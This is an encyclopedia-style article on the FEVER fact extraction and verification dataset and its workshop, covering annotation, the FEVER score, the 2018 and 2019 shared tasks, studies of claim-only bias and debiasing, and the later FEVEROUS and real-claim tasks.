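# FEVER: the fact extraction and verification dataset, workshop and shared tasks

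## The FEVER dataset, the workshop and the first shared task in 2018

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a dataset of 185,445 short factual statements, or claims, each with a judgement on whether Wikipedia supports it. The name also refers to the task that comes with the data, in which a computer program must search Wikipedia for sentences relevant to a claim and return them with one of three verdicts: Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Since November 2018 FEVER has also been a workshop, which meets at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scholarly society for research on computers and language. In most years the workshop has run a shared task, a research contest in which teams build systems for one problem and the organisers score them on the same hidden test data.

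James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos of the University of Sheffield made the dataset with Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal of Amazon's research group in Cambridge. Oana Cocarascu of Imperial College London joined them to organise the workshop. Amazon Research in Cambridge sponsored the first meeting, according to its proceedings, ACL's *Fact Extraction and VERification* (2018). Thorne did part of the work while at Amazon, and a European Union research project supported Vlachos. On the workshop's original page, FEVER's *Fact Extraction and VERification*, the founders gave two reasons for the venture: most of the facts on the web are in free text rather than databases, and much of that text comes from unreliable sources. All five founders were still among the ten editors of ACL's *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026).

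| Year | Host conference | Shared task |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | First FEVER task |
| 2019 | EMNLP | Builder-breaker round |
| 2020 | ACL | None |
| 2021 | EMNLP | FEVEROUS (text and tables) |
| 2022 | ACL | None |
| 2023 | EACL | None |
| 2024 | EMNLP | AVeriTeC (fact-checkers' claims) |
| 2025 | ACL | Second AVeriTeC |
| 2026 | EACL, Rabat | AVerImaTeC (claims with images) |

EMNLP is the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, and EACL is the conference of ACL's European chapter. The hosts up to 2025 and the years of the contests come from ACL's *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), which also reports that a donation from Google paid for labelling that year's test data. The contests seem to bring in many of the workshop's papers. In the ACL Anthology's list, *Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification (FEVER)*, the three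 volumes from years without a contest contain eight or nine papers each, while the four volumes since 2020 from years with a contest contain between 12 and 29. ACL (2026) set 2 October 2026 as the date for telling organisers which workshops its 2027 conferences would host, and a search in early December found no announcement of a tenth FEVER workshop.

### From Wikipedia sentences to claims

Before 2018 there was little data for training such a program. In 2014 Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel built an early collection from the verdicts of fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact. It had 106 claims, and the journalists explained their verdicts in prose that a program could not use as evidence. William Yang Wang's 2017 collection had 12,800 PolitiFact claims, but the classifiers trained on it used only the wording of the claim and some details about the speaker, not sources. The Fake News Challenge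 of the same year drew 50 teams but had only 300 claims, and the teams were given the news articles to compare them with. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) reviewed these datasets in *FEVER* and measured how much data a system needs. The accuracy of their better model was unstable with fewer than 6,000 training examples. Above that, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples.

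Fact-checkers do not produce claims at that rate, so the team had annotators write them. They drew sentences from the June 2017 text of Wikipedia, using the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. These were 5,000 pages from a list of the most visited and the pages they linked to. An annotator received one sentence and wrote claims from it, each about a single fact.

Beside each source sentence, the team showed annotators what it called a dictionary, which contained every term linked in the sentence and the first sentence of each linked page. This was a compromise between claims that only reword the source, which are trivial to check, and claims that draw on anything the annotator knows, which may be impossible to check in Wikipedia. In the example from the guidelines, the source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China describes it as the world's most populous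 country. The annotator can then write that India has a land border with the world's most populous country, a claim that takes two pages to verify.

Next, the annotators altered their own claims in six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with "Barack Obama toured the UK." Annotators could rephrase the claim without changing its meaning, negate it (he has never been there), substitute something similar (he visited France) or something of a different kind (he attended a press dinner in Washington), make it more specific (he made a state visit to London), or make it more general (he visited a country in the EU, which then included the UK). The type of alteration does not determine the verdict, since Obama did visit France as well. Negation caused the most trouble because most annotators simply added "not". The team redesigned the screen to highlight that word and discourage the habit, but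 this did not solve the problem, and a year later cues in the wording of claims became a research subject of their own.

Annotators labelled the claims in a separate step. They were native speakers of US English from a team of 50, and they knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They saw the introductions of that page and of the pages linked from it, could add the introduction of any other page, and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. If they labelled a claim Supported or Refuted, they recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. A group of sentences that is sufficient for the verdict is called an evidence set, and a claim may have several. In 16.82% of cases a claim needs more than one sentence of evidence, and in 12.15% the evidence comes from more than one page.

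### Where Refuted ends

The verdicts describe how a claim relates to the evidence in Wikipedia. The workshop's first page advertised "220,000 true and false claims", but the published dataset is smaller. Its verdicts are not called true or false because, as Thorne and colleagues explain, Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. Annotators had to decide whether the chosen sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it.

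The team used the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as an example of how to settle borderline cases. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer. A person can hold two citizenships, so this description is compatible with the claim, although many people would take it as a refutation. The team told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Refuted is right where only one answer is possible, as with a person's place of birth. A claim that Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013 can also be refuted, because he was dead by then. A claim that someone appeared in a film is harder to refute, because the film must have been released before the person was born or some years before their first role.

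The annotators did not always distinguish Refuted from NotEnoughInfo in the same way. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, reprint the dataset's claim that the comic-book character Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. Annotators labelled it Refuted based on a sentence describing her appearances in American ones. By the reasoning about Shakira, it should be NotEnoughInfo, since a character can appear in both.

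The team estimated how common such disagreements are from the 7,506 claims that five annotators labelled independently. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It is calculated as kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and Pe is the share who would agree if they picked labels at random in the observed proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. FEVER's value is 0.6841. Thorne and colleagues cite 0.7 for an earlier and simpler dataset, whose annotators were given the evidence and did not have to find it.

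The evidence in the dataset is weaker than the verdicts. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against their lists, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so nearly everything they picked was evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. Some of these omissions are harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert listed 34 sentences, mostly about individual films, not all of which are needed. But omissions matter when a program returns a good sentence that the ordinary annotators missed.

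### The FEVER score

The shared task measures systems by label accuracy and FEVER score. Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict, whatever evidence the system returned. The FEVER score, which decided the contest, is stricter. A system earns a point for a claim if its verdict is right and, where the right verdict is Supported or Refuted, the sentences it returned include at least one complete evidence set. The score is the number of points divided by the number of claims.

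For example, verifying the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two sentences, which together form one evidence set. One, from the page on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County, and the other, from the page on the county, describes it as the most populous in the country. A system earns the point for this claim in the FEVER score if it answers Supported and returns both sentences, even if it also returns others. If it answers Supported but returns only the sentence about the riots, the answer counts toward label accuracy but not toward the FEVER score.

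The shared task's test set has 19,998 claims, 6,666 for each verdict. NotEnoughInfo answers need no evidence, so a program that gives that answer every time scores 33.33%. A program that guesses verdicts at random and returns no evidence scores about 11%, because it can earn points only on the NotEnoughInfo claims and gets a third of those right. FEVER scores are best compared with the 33.33%, and several that look like modest successes fall below it.

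### The baseline and where it failed

Thorne and colleagues released a simple baseline system with the data. It works in three steps, and most later systems followed the same order.

The program first retrieves documents. It turns the claim and every Wikipedia page into lists of weighted words and word pairs, giving more weight to terms that occur often in the text and rarely elsewhere. It then keeps the five pages most similar to the claim. On the development set, which is used for tuning systems, those five pages contained a complete evidence set for 55.30% of the claims that need one.

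Sentence selection applies the same kind of comparison to the sentences of the five pages and keeps the best five. After this step, 44.22% of the claims that need evidence still had a complete set. Even with a perfect last step, the system could therefore get at most 62.81% of all claims right, because the third that are NotEnoughInfo need no evidence and only 44.22% of the other two thirds can count as correct. Thorne and colleagues call sentence selection the hardest part of the task, but by their own figures more claims lost their evidence one step earlier, when the pages were chosen.

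The last step is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Usually both texts are given, but a FEVER system has to find one of them, the evidence, and this is largely what makes the task difficult. The baseline joins the five sentences it has retrieved into one passage, and a neural network compares the passage with the claim part by part and outputs a verdict. A network trained on an existing inference dataset scored only 38.54% even when given the correct evidence, so the team trained a new one on FEVER.

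NotEnoughInfo claims have no evidence to train on, so the team tried two substitutes. One was a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia, and the other was a sentence from the page that retrieval ranked highest for the claim. With perfect evidence supplied, the network trained on random sentences scored higher, at 88.00% against 80.82%, but in the full system it scored lower, at 23.53% against 32.57%. It had learned to recognise text on a different subject from the claim. Retrieval instead returns text on the right subject that does not settle the claim, and the network mistook much of this for support or refutation.

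On the test set in their paper, the better version reached a FEVER score of 31.87% and a label accuracy of 50.91%. For about 19% of all claims, then, the system gave the right verdict without the sentences needed to justify it. The team examined 961 of its errors by hand. In 58.27% of them, retrieval had found no correct evidence, while the network had misjudged suitable evidence in only 13.84%. In 21.85%, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed, so at least some of these "errors" were due to incomplete annotation.

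### The contest of July 2018

The organisers opened the scoring for a few days at the end of July 2018 and allowed each team at most ten attempts. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 23 teams took part and 19 of them beat the baseline. UNC-NLP came first with a FEVER score of 64.21%.

| System | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
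|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene (TU Darmstadt) | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| Baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

The baseline score here is 27.45% rather than 31.87% because the test set is different. The 31.87% comes from 9,999 claims published with the dataset, and the 27.45% from the 19,998 claims that the team held back for the contest. UNC-NLP's result is comparable only with the 27.45%. Always answering NotEnoughInfo would score 33.33%, more than the baseline on either set, so beating the baseline was a low bar. Four of the 19 teams that beat it still scored below 33.33%.

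The leading teams kept the three steps, and their most consistent change was to the search for pages. They picked out the names and noun phrases in the claim and looked for pages with matching titles, instead of comparing the claim with the full text of every page. Athene sent each noun phrase to Wikipedia's own search engine. UNC-NLP matched keywords with titles and used the number of visits to each page to help rank the candidates, a sensible guess because the claims came from popular pages. Searching by title accounts for much of the rise in evidence recall, from 47.87% to between 71% and 85% for the top three teams.

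The teams differed more in how they chose sentences. UNC-NLP and Athene trained neural networks to recognise evidence, while the UCL group came second using little more than word matching and a sentence's position in the article.

In the inference step, the teams handled multiple evidence sentences differently. UNC-NLP joined them into one text, as the baseline did, and also gave its network each sentence's score from the previous step. UCL and Athene compared each sentence with the claim separately and combined the results with a small network. UCL then reranked the sentences to keep those consistent with the final verdict. Papelo also processed one sentence at a time, with the page title attached, but used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, pretrained on large amounts of text. Papelo's evidence had by far the highest precision, at 92.18%, but the FEVER score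 does not take precision into account.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because no two teams fed their inference step the same sentences. Thorne and colleagues decline to rank the inference models for that reason. In the table, UNC-NLP beats the baseline by 19 points in label accuracy and by 37 in FEVER score. The baseline's FEVER score was 21 points below its label accuracy, but UNC-NLP's was only four points below, so its correct verdicts nearly always came with the evidence for them. Better inference helped, but better retrieval must account for much of the improvement. The University of Arizona's entry comes close to a controlled experiment, because it kept the baseline's retrieval unchanged and replaced its network with one that ignored the actual words and used features such as negation and overlapping nouns. Its FEVER score was 19.00%, the lowest of all.

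### Missing evidence

The organisers knew from the expert check that their evidence lists had gaps, and the contest offered a way to fill them because 23 teams had searched the same pages. Afterwards, three organisers and volunteers from the teams examined sentences that systems had returned but the answer key lacked. They sampled claims that at least one system had failed on, favouring claims that many systems had failed on and sentences from higher-scoring systems. They had covered 618 claims by the time of the overview.

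For claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, they found 308 further evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences. Only three of these labels were wrong. Errors were much more common among claims labelled NotEnoughInfo, 87 of which did have evidence, 44 in support and 43 against.

The imbalance comes from how annotators chose the labels. Those who chose Supported or Refuted had found a sentence as evidence, whereas those who chose NotEnoughInfo were asserting that no such sentence existed, after spending two or three minutes on a handful of introductions. The 87 cases are 14% of the claims examined, but this is not an estimate for the whole test set because the volunteers deliberately looked where systems had failed. Still, the error clearly put systems at a disadvantage when they found evidence the annotators had overlooked. The scorer marked them wrong for giving the verdict that evidence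 supported, while a system that found nothing and answered NotEnoughInfo got the point.

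## The 2019 builder-breaker round and the search for shortcuts in the data

The same annotators wrote the training claims and the 2018 test claims, and altered both in the same six ways. A system could do well by learning those annotators' habits and still fail on claims that other people wrote. In 2019 the organisers investigated this with a second shared task, FEVER 2.0, in which teams wrote claims to make each other's systems fail. That year a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also measured how well a program could do on FEVER without reading any evidence.

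### Builders, breakers and fixers

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with three phases. In the first, builders trained systems on the FEVER dataset and submitted them as programs that the organisers could run on any claim. Three new teams qualified. The organisers added the top four systems of 2018 and their own baseline, and hosted all eight on a website.

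Next, each breaker wrote up to 1,000 new claims with verdicts and evidence, split equally among the three verdicts. To test their claims before submitting, breakers could send the website a sample of 50 twice a day and get back every system's FEVER score. The organisers then checked the submitted claims and counted a claim as valid if it was grammatical, had the right label and followed the FEVER guidelines. They gave half of each set to the fixers, who could use it to repair a system, and kept the other half as hidden test data.

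### Potency and resilience

Two new measures take the validity of the claims into account. Let c(a) be the share of breaker a's claims that are valid, S the set of systems, and f(s, a) the FEVER score of system s on that breaker's claims. Then

potency(a) = c(a) × (1/|S|) × Σₛ (1 − f(s, a))

resilience(s) = Σₐ c(a) × f(s, a) / Σₐ c(a)

Potency is the average error rate that a breaker causes, reduced in proportion to its invalid claims. Resilience is a system's average FEVER score over all breakers, weighted towards breakers with a larger share of valid claims.

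The most potent breaker was TMLab, which generated most of its claims with a modified version of the language model GPT-2. Its potency was 66.83%, and 84.81% of its claims were valid, so the average error rate it caused, before weighting by validity, was about 79% (66.83 / 84.81). The team NbAuzDrLqg caused errors about as often, but more than a third of its claims were invalid, so its potency was only 51.54%.

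| Breaker | Claims in hidden test | Valid (%) | Error rate before weighting (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.81 | 79 | 66.83 |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.44 | 69 | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.71 | 80 | 51.54 |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.33 | 60 | 49.68 |

These error rates should be compared with the systems' error rate on ordinary claims. On the 2018 test set, the eight systems had an average FEVER score of 58.3%, an error rate of about 42%. A fifth breaker, Papelo, submitted only NotEnoughInfo claims and did not qualify.

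The claim counts come from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the Columbia University team that competed as CUNLP. Resilience does not account for these counts, and TMLab's 79 claims had slightly more weight in it than CUNLP's 501.

### Every system lost ground

| System | FEVER score on 2018 test set (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| UCL | 62.52 | 35.83 |
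| DOMLIN (new) | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP (new) | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI (new) | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

On ordinary claims, two of the three new systems beat UNC, the 2018 winner. Both used BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released after the first contest. The order changed on the breakers' claims. DOMLIN had the best FEVER score, but Papelo, which came fourth in 2018, had the best resilience, and UNC fell from 64.21% to 30.47%. Because the breakers had to balance the three verdicts, a program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have scored about 33%, and five of the eight systems scored lower.

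CUNLP was the only team to submit a fixed system. It added a network that reranks the candidate pages, to find pages that the claim does not name, and rules for handling dates. Given a claim that a Soviet republic still belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", the system calculates 2012, compares it with the year 1991 in the evidence and answers Refuted. The FEVER score rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%, and resilience by 3.69 points to 36.61%. But CUNLP had also been a breaker, and it designed the fixes for the kinds of claim it had written itself, which made up about a quarter of the weight in the resilience score. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the fixed system would withstand other teams' attacks.

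The repairs also worked unevenly. On CUNLP's own claims in the half that fixers could see, the FEVER score for altered dates rose from 27.46% to 42.25%. For claims that need evidence from several pages, the rate at which the system found the evidence rose from 29.07% to 45.35%, but the rate at which it gave the right verdict fell from 55.81% to 33.72%. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the system had learned a bias in the claims or in the distribution of verdicts.

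### The claims that defeated the systems

The breakers recorded how they made each claim, so the organisers could average the eight systems' results for each kind of claim. The counts below include only valid claims.

| Kind of claim | Breaker | Claims | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pages to combine | CUNLP | 130 | 51.64 | 31.54 |
| Several pages and dates to compare | CUNLP | 24 | 24.48 | 8.33 |
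| Altered dates | CUNLP | 94 | 34.18 | 27.53 |
| Replaced words | CUNLP | 71 | 29.08 | 28.87 |
| Two claims joined by "and" | CUNLP | 50 | 42.50 | 38.25 |
| Comparisons of size | NbAuzDrLqg | 38 | 16.12 | 0.00 |
| Generated text | TMLab | 44 | 40.63 | 38.07 |
| Paraphrase | TMLab | 9 | 43.06 | 0.00 |

To make a claim that needs evidence from several pages, CUNLP took an existing claim and described something in it indirectly. The claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy became a claim that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. A system then has to find the director's page without being given his name. For the altered dates, the team used rules that turn "in 2001" into "4 years before 2005" or "before 2008". CUNLP's hardest claims combined both problems, such as the claim that Indiana gained statehood within the lifetime of the territory's first governor.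 To check it, a system must identify the governor as William Henry Harrison and find that he died in 1841, after Indiana became a state in 1816.

Every system got a FEVER score of zero on two kinds of claim. NbAuzDrLqg filled templates with geographic regions so that a system had to chain comparisons of area, and TMLab paraphrased Wikipedia sentences using words from other texts. The score requires a complete evidence set along with the right verdict, and no system returned both for any of these claims. On TMLab's nine paraphrases, the eight systems gave the right verdict 31 times out of 72 (43.06%), though with three verdicts to choose from, some of these must have been luck. The paraphrases point to a weakness in retrieval, which relied heavily on words that a claim shares with a page or its title, but nine claims are too few to measure it.

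### Sixty-five rewriting rules

The organisers' own attack served as a standard for the breakers to beat. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) describes 65 rules for rewriting existing claims that match common patterns, such as "X was directed by Y". Of these, 23 keep the meaning, 19 negate the claim and 23 both negate and rephrase it. For example, the FEVER claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt* is Refuted, because he produced it and Peter Yates directed it. Changing the claim to "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" keeps the verdict the same, while inserting "not" changes it to Supported. The original evidence applies to both new claims, so nobody has to search for it again.

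Label accuracy fell by 11 to 29 points on the rewritten claims, though a human reader would find them barely more difficult. Most systems still found nearly as much evidence as before, so the loss came mainly from the inference step. One inference network's accuracy fell from 88.50% to 48.85% on the claims with rephrased negations, even though it was given the correct evidence. In a later paper, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues found rewriting rules of this kind more potent than automatic paraphrasing and another recent method.

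The trial also suggests why Papelo did so well on resilience. It answered NotEnoughInfo for most of the rewritten claims, which earns about a third of the points on a balanced set. Papelo's first place in 2019 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was better than the other systems at verifying the breakers' claims.

### Verdicts from the wording alone

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that the systems relied on how many words the claim and evidence shared. The MIT group found another shortcut, in the claims themselves. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to predict the verdict from the claim alone. It reached a label accuracy of 61.7% on the development set, where chance gives 33.3%. UNC's system, which did read evidence, was only 8 points better.

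BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it might have picked up some of the answers there. To test this, the group trained an older kind of classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations that carry some general knowledge and 54.1% with random ones. General knowledge therefore contributed little, at least in this classifier, and most of its success came from patterns in the claims.

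The group looked for these patterns by ranking pairs of words with a measure known as local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase, l is a verdict, and p stands for a share in the data. The first factor is large when the phrase and the verdict often occur together, and the second is large when the verdict is more common with the phrase than overall. The top phrase for Refuted was "did not". Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training data and 90% in the development data. For "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", the shares in the training data were between 87% and 89%. The figure for "did not" reflects the annotators' habit of adding "not", which the FEVER team had tried to discourage.

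### The symmetric test set

A cue like this does no harm if a system ignores it and goes by the evidence. To find out whether systems do, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the wording of a claim is useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stand in the same relation but state the opposite facts. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

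| | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played only for the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| Claim: Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim occurs once with each verdict, so a claim-only classifier can get no more than half of the pairs right. The group expanded 239 FEVER pairs into 956 this way. Two people labelled 285 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases.

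NSMN, the inference network from UNC's system, had an accuracy of 81.8% on the Supported and Refuted claims of the development set. On the newly written pairs it had 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Wording may not explain the whole drop. Some of the new evidence contradicts the real world, as with Johnson and the Giants, and a network that relies on facts learned in training will get those pairs wrong too. The task requires a verdict based on the evidence supplied, and a network that relies on either wording or learned facts does not meet that requirement.

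The group then tried to weaken the cues in training by giving extra weight to examples that go against them, such as Supported claims that contain "did not". This lowered the weighted share of Refuted among claims with that phrase from 83% to 35%. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs but fell by 1.6 points on ordinary claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) also report five repeat runs with their published code, in which the average gain was 4.16 points and accuracy on ordinary claims no longer fell. Most of the accuracy gap between ordinary and new pairs, which had been about 28 points, remained.

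### Does the FEVER score guard against this?

A claim-only classifier would have done badly in the 2018 shared task. Because it returns no evidence sentences, it can earn points only on NotEnoughInfo claims, so its FEVER score cannot exceed 33.33% however accurate its verdicts are. To that extent, the 61.7% figure overstates the problem.

The protection is weaker for a complete system, because the FEVER score does not test whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Suppose a team had combined Athene's search, which had an evidence recall of 85.19% in 2018, with the MIT classifier. If the classifier were equally accurate for all three verdicts and its errors were independent of the search's, the FEVER score would be roughly 61.7% × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.852), or 56%, slightly below the 57.36% that Papelo scored to come fourth in that contest. The real contestants did give their networks the evidence,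 but NSMN's result on the symmetric pairs makes it likely that the winning system based some of its verdicts on the claims' wording. The criticism does not apply to the progress in retrieval, since the cues in a claim do not help a system find a page.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) got better results than reweighting in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They trained a claim-only model alongside the main one, multiplying the probabilities that the two assigned to each verdict, and discarded the claim-only model after training. When the claim-only model is right, the combined error is small, so the main model learns little from that example. It learns most from claims whose wording misleads the claim-only model. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.49% to 66.25% on the symmetric set and did not fall on ordinary claims.

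Another approach is to train on symmetric pairs. The MIT group had released a larger version of its set, with 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing. Scores on this version are not comparable with the earlier ones. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained BERT further on the 708 pairs and raised its accuracy on the 712 test pairs from 74.77% to 87.07%. Its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims dropped from 86.88% to 78.82%, partly because the symmetric pairs have only two verdicts. Adding a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for the original task limited the drop on FEVER, to 82.23%, and kept most of the gain on symmetric pairs, at 85.11%.

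Training on additional data with contrasting evidence largely avoided this trade-off. In *Get Your Vitamin C!*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected over 100,000 Wikipedia edits that change a fact, and had annotators write claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other does not. A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence was swapped for a version that called for a different verdict. Adding the new data to its training raised this to 86%. For a larger model, adding the new data to FEVER raised accuracy on the symmetric set from 87.08% to 94.80% and lowered it on FEVER by only 0.42 points.

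*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) changed how a system reaches its verdict. It matches each part of the claim with a part of the evidence and labels the logical relation between them, such as equivalence or contradiction. A fixed procedure then derives the verdict from the sequence of relations. Without training on symmetric pairs, ProoFVer reached 81.70%, against 68.49% for the better of the two conventional systems in the same comparison.

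Both groups also tested their models on claims from FEVER 2.0, with label accuracies of 82.51% for the best model trained on the Wikipedia edits and 82.79% for *ProoFVer*. Both figures are far above Papelo's resilience of 37.31%, but the edit-trained model was tested without NotEnoughInfo claims and was given the correct evidence, so it did not have to search for the pages that the 2019 systems had struggled to find. The symmetric set is just as narrow. As *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) points out, it has two verdicts and uses only claims that a single sentence can settle.

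Claim-only classifiers remain hard to beat on some newer datasets. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four collections of claims. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about the climate, a claim-only model had the highest accuracy, at 61.8%, beating language models that received retrieved evidence and the two best systems from the FEVER workshop's 2025 contest. The comparison somewhat favours the claim-only model because, unlike the language models, it was trained on ClimateCheck and could learn how often each verdict occurs there. Poor retrieval from nearly 400,000 abstracts also held back the other systems. But on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, the runner-up of the 2025 contest reached 70.2%, while the trained claim-only models stayed below 47%.

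## Later shared tasks on tables, fact-checkers' claims and images, 2021 to 2026

FEVER's claims average only 9.4 words, its evidence leaves out tables, and NotEnoughInfo answers need no evidence. The organisers designed the 2021 task, FEVEROUS, to remove these limitations. For the three tasks from 2024 to 2026, they replaced invented claims with ones that professional fact-checkers had examined. These claims were text-only at first and later came with images.

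### FEVEROUS: evidence in tables

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 87,026 claims with an average length of 25.3 words. The evidence can be sentences, table cells or both, from almost any part of a Wikipedia article. In one claim, the Italian politician Roberto Fico received 57,119 votes in Naples in the 2018 election. A table on his page lists 61,819, so the claim is labelled Refuted.

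Annotators started from a table or four consecutive sentences and wrote three claims: one using only that material, one that also needed other parts of Wikipedia, and one that altered an earlier claim. Other annotators then searched for evidence and chose the verdicts. Their agreement on verdicts (kappa) was 0.65, slightly below FEVER's. It was 0.92 when they had picked the same evidence, so most disagreements came from finding different evidence.

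For FEVEROUS, the team also changed how annotators chose between Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Annotators asked themselves whether the claim would have misled them, given what they had found. "Shakira is Canadian" is NotEnoughInfo under the FEVER guidelines but Refuted in FEVEROUS.

To avoid cues like those in FEVER, where a claim's wording hinted at its verdict, the team measured the association between words and verdicts throughout annotation and found no strong link. A classifier that saw only the claims reached 58% accuracy, against 56% for always choosing the most common verdict. The classifier's accuracy is not much lower than on FEVER, but nearly all of it now comes from some verdicts being more common than others.

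The FEVEROUS score works like the FEVER score, except that NotEnoughInfo answers also need a complete evidence set. For these claims, annotators recorded the most relevant material they found, even though it was not enough to support or refute the claim. A system can return up to five sentences and 25 table cells.

Twelve teams took part in the final phase in July 2021, and five beat the baseline. The results come from *Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021). The last three columns show scores on claims that need only text, only tables, or both.

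| Team | Label accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | FEVEROUS score (%) | Text | Tables | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bust a move! | 56 | 43 | 27 | 35 | 23 | 22 |
| Papelo | 58 | 35 | 26 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| NCU | 52 | 39 | 25 | 32 | 21 | 23 |
| Baseline | 46 | 29 | 18 | 27 | 12 | 12 |

Papelo did best on tables, possibly because it precomputed comparisons between numbers and gave them to its network as hints. It scored 21% on 740 claims that required numerical reasoning, compared with 11% for the overall winner.

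Neither Bust a move! nor Papelo ever answered NotEnoughInfo, although this was the right verdict for 19% of the test claims. This was sensible under the scoring rule. A system that has not found a complete evidence set scores zero whatever its answer, so NotEnoughInfo is no longer a safe answer after a failed search. If the system has found one, the claim is about four times as likely to be Supported or Refuted as NotEnoughInfo, assuming the search works equally well for all verdicts. With the winner's evidence recall of 43%, recognising every NotEnoughInfo claim would have added only about 8 points (0.19 × 0.43), and each Supported or Refuted claim mistaken for NotEnoughInfo could have lost the credit for that claim.

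The training data made such mistakes likely, because only 3% of its claims were labelled NotEnoughInfo. Papelo tried to create more examples by giving that label to claims when its search had found incomplete evidence, but its network then predicted NotEnoughInfo far too often. The two best FEVEROUS scores therefore do not show whether a system can recognise insufficient evidence.

### The case for real claims

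FEVEROUS claims are still much simpler than real ones, as the dataset's creators acknowledge. The dataset leaves out cherry-picking, for instance, in which someone takes a true fact out of context to mislead.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, also pointed out that evidence contradicting real misinformation may not exist. An invented false claim usually contradicts a fact already in Wikipedia, such as the language of the television network Telemundo. But before fact-checkers examined the false claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, nobody had a reason to write that it would not. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

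Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 claims, 75 of which were suitable for a text-based system. For 20 of those 75 (27%), the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 (65%), they had to establish what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. A program that searches for the claim's content may find the law, but its text does not show that the claimant relied on it.

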